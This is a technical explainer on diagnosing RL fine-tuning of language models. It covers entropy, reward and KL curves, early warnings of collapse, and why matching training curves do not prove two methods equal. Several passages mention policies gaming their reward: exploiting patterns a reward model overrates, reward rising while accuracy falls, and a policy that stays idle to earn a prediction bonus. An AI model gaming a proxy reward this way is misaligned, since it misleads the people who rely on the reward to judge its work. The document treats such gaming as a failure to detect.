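*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ASPO (asymmetric importance sampling policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO. It also combines these curves into explicit criteria for distinguishing healthy convergence from a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though better policies exist.

| Curve | Healthy convergence | Local optimum |
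|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls gradually, then settles slightly above zero | Falls quickly toward zero |
| Reward | Rises steadily to a high, stable plateau | Stops improving |
| Clip fraction | Stable late in training | Stays high without meaningful updates |
| KL to the reference | Stable late in training | No criterion given |

They explain the second column using the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and multiplies it by this ratio. If a token in a successful response has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is only 1/9, although its probability needs to rise the most. Tokens that have already gained probability get more weight and gain still more. ASPO inverts the ratio for successful responses, which would give the token that fell a weight of 9, and limits extreme weights. Without that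 limit, the gradient norm spiked.

Wang and colleagues tested this with math problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under GRPO, entropy fell fast while repetition, clip fraction and KL rose at an increasing rate. Under ASPO, these curves changed more slowly and leveled off. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 61.6% with GRPO, 63.5% with the ratios removed and 65.0% with ASPO.

The criteria are partly circular. A flat reward counts as healthy if it is high and as a local optimum if it is not, but the observer does not know how high the reward could go. The phrase "without meaningful updates" likewise assumes a judgement about progress. The entropy criterion does not depend on the outcome, but it sets no threshold for "quickly" or "slightly above zero".

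Near-zero entropy also does not prove that an optimum is only local. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.001, and GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at this value even the best policy is extremely narrow whenever rewards differ slightly. The entropy criterion therefore suits RLHF, where scores rarely tie, less well than mathematics, where all correct answers earn the same reward.

A comparison with a second run is stronger evidence. ASPO started from the same model as GRPO, learned more slowly at first and later overtook it in both reward and accuracy. GRPO had therefore plateaued below what was achievable from that model, which could not have been established from its curves alone.

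### How early the signals come

A fair test of a warning sign sets the thresholds on some runs and applies them to others. Wang (2026) did this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that learned household tasks in a text simulation. Wang trained them using GRPO, with a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Many runs ended with a policy that stayed in familiar places, predicted perfectly and completed no tasks. The share of repeated actions was 0.93 for a collapsed policy and 0.21 for a healthy one.

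The rule raises an alarm once entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95% and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Its thresholds come from four collapsed runs. Of fourteen other runs, three collapsed, and the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps beforehand. The other eleven stayed healthy during training, and the rule raised an alarm in one of them. That run later scored below the baseline in a fuller evaluation, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

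The rule caught three out of three collapses and raised one false alarm in eleven healthy runs, but these samples are small. If the runs were independent, the results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 36%. Two of the healthy runs had also helped motivate the rule, and Wang never applied it to five later collapses. The rule could not have caught another kind of collapse at 8 billion parameters, in which responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens and episodes did not run to their maximum length.

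Monitoring entropy alone would have produced false alarms. Entropy dipped to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding and to 0.094 in another that never collapsed. In a third run, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. After a collapse, entropy recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 while the policy still solved nothing, so someone who opened the log late could mistake the entropy curve for that of a healthy run. Removing the extra reward or changing the normalisation did not restore a collapsed policy, so even a short warning is valuable.

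Timing might distinguish harmless dips in entropy from harmful ones. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes a dip as comparatively harmless after the reward has levelled off and dangerous before then. Its argument is about when a mathematical model of the reward curve stops being valid, and the rule fails on at least one of Wang's runs, where entropy dipped to 0.04 before the largest improvement.

Other signals may appear sooner. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), the gap between the generation engine's probabilities and the trainer's grew noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal, and all three were abnormal by the time training collapsed. The experimenters had deliberately distorted the token weights in that run, so it does not show how often the gap grows first in ordinary training.

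Lead times from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the definition of collapse. Wang dates collapse to the first evaluation in a lasting stretch with a success rate of at most 6.5%. Performance starts to fall before then, and the lead time measured to the start of that fall is only 15 to 30 steps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, dates collapse to the step at which the accuracy of this reward falls below 1%.

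Averages can also hide a collapse. Microsoft (2026) describes models that use tools, such as search, becoming unstable without any sign in the overall entropy, reward or KL. The text that follows a tool's output can be very unlikely under the reference model. If 5% of tokens come after tool calls and have a KL of 1 nat each, while the rest have 0.02, the average is only about 0.07. Separate curves for each type of prompt or context would reveal the problem.

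Apart from the work of Zheng and colleagues, almost all the evidence on these signals comes from tasks with rewards that a program can check. In those tasks, a collapse usually lowers the reward, and a signal is early if it appears before the drop. But the reward can also rise during a collapse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about small training runs with verifiable rewards, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward may never drop in RLHF either. The event to predict there is a fall in human preference, so measuring how early a signal appears would require human comparisons at many checkpoints, across runs that fail and runs that do not.

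### Joint patterns and deciding checks

Each curve has more than one possible explanation, but looking at the curves together can rule some out. The table is based on the mechanisms and experiments above. Nobody has validated it as a set of diagnostic rules, so the last column is more important than the middle one.

| Joint pattern | Likely causes | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward up, KL up, entropy down, length up | The policy exploits a pattern that the reward model overrates, or it gives fuller and better answers | Have people compare its responses with an earlier checkpoint's, at similar lengths |
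| Reward and KL flat, entropy steady, clip fraction low | Convergence, or a false plateau from a shrinking learning rate | Resume with the learning rate from the middle of the run |
| Reward flat, entropy near zero, repetition up, clip fraction high | The policy is stuck, or the optimum itself is narrow | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with another seed; a higher penalised reward at the same β means that the policy was stuck |
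| Reward flat, entropy high, gradient norm low | Responses to the same prompt score alike, or a large β keeps the optimum near the reference model | Measure the reward spread within prompts, then lower β if the spread is large |
| Reward drops after a spike in gradient norm and KL to the previous policy | One destructive update, or a mismatch between generation engine and trainer | Score the same batch in both programs; if they agree, repeat the step with a lower learning rate |
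| Reward up, KL up, entropy up | Strange or broken text, or variety that an entropy bonus pays for | Read samples and compute their perplexity under the reference model |
| Mean reward up slightly, with a long upper tail | An exploit that works on some prompts, or real gains on those prompts | Have people compare the top-scoring responses with earlier ones to the same prompts |
| KL keeps climbing under a strong penalty | The reward still outweighs the penalty, or the KL estimator gives the wrong gradient where the program uses it | Double β; if the KL curve does not change, suspect the gradient |
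| Reward up, KL clearly below zero | The tokens come from a distribution other than the policy's | Sample a new batch at temperature 1 without truncation or a minimum length |

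## Why similar curves do not make two methods equal

Each point on a training curve is an average over many responses, so two policies can have the same curve while producing very different responses. Overlapping reward curves therefore don't show that two methods work equally well, though researchers may read them that way when they compare a model trained with PPO to a copy trained with a new algorithm.

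### Two policies with the same curves

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The reference model writes four responses equally often, each 50 tokens long. Response A is correct. Response B is wrong but sounds just as confident. The reward model cannot check medical facts, so it gives A and B 1 point each. Responses C and D are vague and get 0. After training, policy P writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, while policy Q does the reverse.

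| | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KL to the reference (nats) | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Penalised reward | 0.50 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
| Entropy over responses (nats) | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Length (tokens) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 25% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

P and Q have the same reward, KL, length and entropy, yet Q answers correctly less often than the reference model it was trained from. If both policies answered the same user, P would be right and Q wrong 81% of the time, and the reverse would happen 1% of the time.

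Luck early in training can decide which of these policies a run ends up near. If the first batches contain more of A than of B, the updates strengthen A more, and later batches contain even more of it. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward an even split. At β = 0.05, it makes B worth 0.11 points more than A under policy P, a difference that noise in the advantages can easily outweigh.

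The penalised reward has a single optimal policy, so two methods with the same reward model, reference model and β would produce the same model if both reached the optimum exactly. Policies that only come close to the optimum can still differ considerably. The shortfall in penalised reward equals β × KL(π‖π*), so at β = 0.05 a policy can be 2 nats from the optimal policy and lose only 0.1 points. For example, a policy that always writes the same response is about 2 nats away if the optimal policy would write that response 14% of the time. At β = 0.5, the same shortfall allows only 0.2 nats, so matching curves are better evidence of matching policies when the penalty is strong.

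Two policies can also have the same loss but produce very different responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example for DPO, in which the policy learns directly from comparisons. Suppose the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and the other preferring 2 to 1. If the reference model produces both responses equally often, every policy that also produces them equally often has the lowest possible loss. One such policy produces each response half the time, while another almost never produces either and nearly always produces a third response that no rater saw.

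Their measurements on real models agree with this. They trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and compared the training statistics with win rates judged by GPT-4. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy in picking the preferred response had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates. The relation disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

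### KLQ and PPO

A direct test of two online methods comes from Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Their method, KLQ, learns an action-value Q(s, a), which predicts the total penalised reward that follows if the policy writes token a after text s. They define it through the policy itself:

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s)$$

V(s) is the predicted value of the text so far. The equation is the formula for the optimal policy, rearranged and applied to one token at a time. Training computes a target for Q from the rewards that followed the token, then minimises the squared difference between Q and that target. Since Q includes the policy's probability, fitting Q also changes the policy. When a token turns out better than Q predicted, the update makes it more probable.

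KLQ has a simpler loss than PPO and no clipping. Brown and colleagues prove that, if each update exactly minimises its loss, KLQ is equivalent to a version of PPO that penalises KL to the previous policy instead of clipping. The strength of that penalty depends on a KLQ setting, and is zero at the value they used in their experiments. It is therefore not very surprising that KLQ and PPO have similar training curves.

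The experiments compared KLQ and PPO on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, and on HH, a set of Anthropic conversations in which the model has to write a helpful and harmless reply. The policies had 1 billion parameters. Each run covered 75,000 responses in about 390 batches of 192 and took around five hours on four GPUs. Both methods used TRL's default settings, which its developers had tuned for PPO, so these did not favour KLQ.

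The reward curves ended at similar levels on both tasks, although KLQ lagged at times on HH. Scores on held-out prompts showed the same pattern. Brown and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient and plotted each finished model's held-out score against its KL. These plots estimate each method's frontier, the highest reward it can reach at each KL. The two frontiers were very similar, but neither rose steadily. A true frontier cannot fall as KL increases, because a larger KL budget still allows every policy that a smaller one allowed. The dips must come from noise or from runs that did not reach the best policy for their KL, and their size roughly indicates how large a difference between the methods could go unnoticed in the plot.

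When GPT-4o mini compared the final models' responses, however, KLQ won more often than PPO at every KL coefficient on both tasks, most clearly at high coefficients on TL;DR. The comparison used 32 validation prompts and presented each pair of responses in both orders, giving 64 verdicts per coefficient on each task.

Each of these win rates is imprecise. If the judge prefers the same response in both orders, the second verdict adds no information, so the effective sample is 32 prompts and the standard error near 50% is 8.8 points. The published error bars are 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. The agreement across coefficients is better evidence because each coefficient has its own pair of training runs. However, all the tests use the same 32 prompts, so a few that happen to suit KLQ would raise its win rate at every coefficient.

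The judge and the reward models also measured different things. The HH reward model was, according to its name, a helpfulness model, while the judge's instructions also covered honesty, safety and clarity. The TL;DR reward model had 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues' reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, so equal scores from such a model are weak evidence of equal quality.

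Response length could also explain the result. Brown and colleagues do not report it, and a judge that favours longer answers would prefer the policy that wrote more. They suggest that KLQ generalises better because it handles the KL penalty in a more principled way, but they did not test this, and limited compute allowed them few repeat runs. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that overlapping curves mean equal models, but it is too small to establish that KLQ is better than PPO.

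### Four ways to apply the same penalty

In experiments from December 2025, Shah and colleagues compared methods that differ only in how they apply the KL penalty. They used verifiable rewards, with a program checking answers to school competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled five responses per problem, and used the average reward of the other four as the baseline for each response. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

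| Placement | Average effect of its gradient | Training behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Penalises the intended KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None, since the gradient averages zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased, and can push the policy away from the reference model | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Penalises roughly the forward KL at each token | Stable |

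With k1 in the loss, the penalty should have no effect on average, and the stable runs performed much like training without a penalty. Shah and colleagues attribute the unstable runs to noise from the penalty's gradient. But Llama was stable at a β of 0.1 and unstable at 0.05, 0.3 and 1, whereas noise alone would make the smallest β the safest. Some of these outcomes were probably due to chance. For Qwen, the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other on whether the run at 0.1 was stable.

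The accuracy curves are enough to reject k3 in the reward. Choosing between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss is harder, because both gave stable curves. After 250 training steps, Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 6.2% higher on mathematics and 19.1% higher on the science questions. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 53.1% correct would count as 6.2%.

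Llama showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. The correct gradient helped both models, but it does not always help most outside the training domain. The final scores average 32 answers per question over three seeds, and the paper does not specify whether each seed was a separate training run. If the seeds were not separate runs, the scores do not reflect how much results vary between runs.

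The gap may also reflect a difference in penalty strength, since the same β need not have the same strength in the reward as in the loss. Lower values of β gave better results with both placements, so a weaker penalty was better in this setting. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model in forward KL, but either a stronger penalty or any method that trains on the forward KL would do that. They also found lower entropy with k1 in the reward, and concluded that neither measurement directly explains the difference in performance.

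One of their extra experiments supports the gradient explanation. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient without changing the estimator. At β = 0.1, after 150 steps, this combination, k1 in the reward, and k1 in both places all beat k3 in the loss alone. In the earlier two-token example, adding k3 to the reward strengthens the pull toward the reference model from 0.300 to 0.347, so a weaker penalty is not an obvious reason for the improvement. Comparing the placements at equal KL instead of equal β would be a more direct test.

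The ranking also depended on the training setup. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the run without a KL penalty did best. They then trained the same model on number puzzles using responses from older versions of the policy, as large training systems often do to save time. When the responses were 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training without a penalty was unstable, but training with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stayed stable.

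None of these experiments used a reward model. In RLHF, the penalty also limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, so a placement that does better on mathematics might do worse there.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Matching two methods by KL seems fairer than matching them by β, but methods differ in how much reward they gain per nat. Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case, and the formula given earlier for its KL is easy to derive. Rank the reference model's responses to a prompt from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), and call a response's rank u. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws has rank u with density nu^{n−1}, since any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The log ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the responses that best-of-n selects, log u averages −1/n,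 so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. If the reference model always writes the same answer, the best of 1,000 draws is that answer, and the true KL is 0 instead of 5.9.

Best-of-n gains nearly as much reward as its KL allows. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. No policy with the same KL, 5.9 nats, could gain more than √(2 × 5.9), or 3.44, standard deviations, so best-of-1,000 achieves 94% of the maximum.

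Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the initial model. PPO changes the model's parameters, and each update builds on the last, so changes that have nothing to do with reward can accumulate. Suppose a PPO policy improves the content of its answers exactly as much as best-of-1,000 does, but also changes its phrasing by 0.1 nats per token in ways that don't affect the reward. Over 200 tokens, the phrasing adds 20 nats. The policy then has a KL of 25.9 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000, at the same reward.

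The average KL can also stay small when behaviour changes a lot. If a policy learns to give dangerous advice on 1% of prompts, and KL rises by 5 nats on each of them, the average rises by only 0.05 nats.

The choice of horizontal axis can therefore change which method looks better. When plotted against KL, gold reward rises and later falls at a lower KL for best-of-n than for PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, but then peaked at a higher gold reward. Neither plot shows how many responses each method has to generate, which for best-of-1,000 is 1,000 for every answer it returns.

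Even training methods that look similar can end at different KLs with the same β. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO and SLiC. A chart of the three methods at a single β would mostly compare how far each had moved from the reference model.

Comparing two methods at a single KL can mislead because their frontiers can cross. Rafailov and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that corrects for length. The corrected version had higher win rates once length was taken into account, but ordinary DPO did better at low KL. Which method is better depends on how far the policy is allowed to move and on whether extra length counts as an improvement.

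### Small test sets

If training curves can't show whether two methods are equally good, researchers have to test the finished models. Many published tests use too few comparisons to support the differences they report. The 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of independent comparisons.

| Independent comparisons | Margin of error (points) | Example |
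|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±17 | KLQ against PPO, if the judge always agrees with itself |
| 64 | ±12 | KLQ against PPO, if the two orders count as independent |
| 160 | ±7.7 | PPO and DPO in OpenRLHF |
| 500 | ±4.4 | The length experiments by Singhal and colleagues |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 | |

In *OpenRLHF*, a report on the open-source training library of that name, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and with DPO. In the PPO run, reward rose steadily while KL and loss remained stable. GPT-4 compared each model with the SFT model on 160 prompts. PPO won 63.5% of the time and DPO 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

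Both methods clearly improved on the SFT model, since PPO's win rate is 3.5 standard errors above 50% and DPO's is 2.6. But the 3.5-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. If the two errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 5.4 points, and two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about half the time. Using the same prompts for both probably makes the errors partly cancel, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 3.8 points, which is still larger than the gap. With independent errors, a gap of this size would need roughly ten times as many prompts to reach two standard errors.

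Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PPO outperforms DPO, and suggest that DPO may be more sensitive to text unlike its training data. DPO may have this weakness, but the test does not establish that it performs worse than PPO. PPO's answers were also 12% longer on average, which could have raised its win rate with GPT-4. The test never compared the two models directly, and a higher win rate against the SFT model does not guarantee a win in a direct comparison, because the two models may beat the SFT model on different prompts.

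### Variation between runs

Evaluating on more prompts reduces the error from choosing prompts, but not the variation between training runs that Ziegler and colleagues saw in their KL values. Suppose that a model's measured quality varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. Averaging five runs of each method reduces it to 1.9 points.

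Pooling comparisons across training runs can easily make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a researcher trains five pairs of models, with one model from each method and the same seed within each pair, and runs 500 comparisons per pair. The new method wins 54%, 47%, 58%, 51% and 55%, or 53% on average. If the researcher treats these as 2,500 independent comparisons, the margin of error is ±2 points and the new method appears to be better. But there are only five pairs of runs, and the spread between them gives a margin of ±5.2 points, so the true average could well be 50%.

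Smoothing can give the same false impression. A moving average over 20 batches reduces independent batch noise by a factor of about 4.5, but it doesn't correct the curve if an unlucky seed has left the whole run half a point too low. Smoothing also hides sudden events, because a 2-point spike in a single batch becomes a 0.1-point bump.

The frontier plots by Brown and colleagues need more careful reading because the points they smooth over are models from different training runs. The scatter of individual runs around the smoothed line is a better guide to what a new run would do than the line itself, which makes it look as if the method would reliably reach each reward along it.

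Choosing the best checkpoint adds a further bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors with a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest measured rate will overstate the true rate by 3.4 points on average. A method whose developers evaluated ten checkpoints would then seem better than one whose developers evaluated only the last.

### What a fair comparison would take

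A fair comparison starts both methods from the same SFT model, with the same reward model and prompts, and gives each the same budget for tuning. Using identical settings instead may favor one method. The defaults in the KLQ experiment came from PPO, and KLQ might do better with its own. Researchers should also decide before training which checkpoint they will evaluate, such as the last one or the one with the highest score on a separate set of prompts.

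Researchers should then run each method at several values of β, with several seeds at each value. They should measure the KL of all finished models the same way, on new samples at temperature 1, and plot quality against KL, showing every run. If one method is better at every KL, the choice is simple. If the frontiers cross, the researchers should report the range of KL in which each method is better. For methods as different as PPO and best-of-n, it makes more sense to compare the best quality each achieves and the compute needed to run it.

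Comparing two methods requires a measure of quality other than the reward model that trained the policies. The two models' responses should be compared directly, on at least several hundred prompts. Using two language-model judges from different model families, and showing each judge every pair in both orders, would reveal some of the errors that a single judge makes. People should also compare at least a subset of the responses, since two language models can share a bias.

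The PPO runs in which Singhal and colleagues rewarded only length suggest that response length needs its own analysis. One option is to report a length-controlled win rate beside the overall one, for example by counting only pairs of responses whose lengths differ by less than 10%.

The tests should also include tasks outside the training prompts. For a model trained on conversations, these could be factual questions, mathematics and requests it should refuse. In the Qwen experiment by Shah and colleagues, the relative gap was three times as large on science questions as on mathematics.

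This takes a lot of compute. Two methods with five values of β and five seeds require 50 runs. Each run in the KLQ experiment took five hours on four GPUs, so 50 runs would take 1,000 GPU-hours for models of only 1 billion parameters. Three values of β and three seeds would take 360 GPU-hours. Teams that train much larger models will rarely have enough compute for either, so they should report a small difference between single runs as unresolved.

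### Comparing runs of one method

Curves are more useful for comparing runs of the same method. If two runs share the algorithm, reward model, reference model, β, prompts and sampling settings, their rewards are on the same scale and their KL values measure the same thing.

To choose settings, Brown and colleagues repeated training with different learning rates and compared the held-out reward curves. The evaluations were noisy, but differences between learning rates persisted after smoothing. TRL's default was a good choice for both algorithms. They also varied λ, which controls how far the training targets rely on later rewards instead of the model's own predictions. The default of 0.95 was close to the best by the end of training, but the model learned faster at the start with some larger values, so comparing only the first part of the curves could have led to a worse choice.

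Curves can also be enough to rule out a method. If the proxy reward never rises, or the policy's accuracy collapses as it did with k3 in the reward, evaluating the outputs with a judge is unlikely to change that conclusion. A similar rise in two curves is much weaker evidence that the methods are equal, because the policies may have learned to write different things.

Even under fixed settings, the run with the highest reward may not be the best. Among Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, the one with the highest penalised reward produced a model that writes without spaces.
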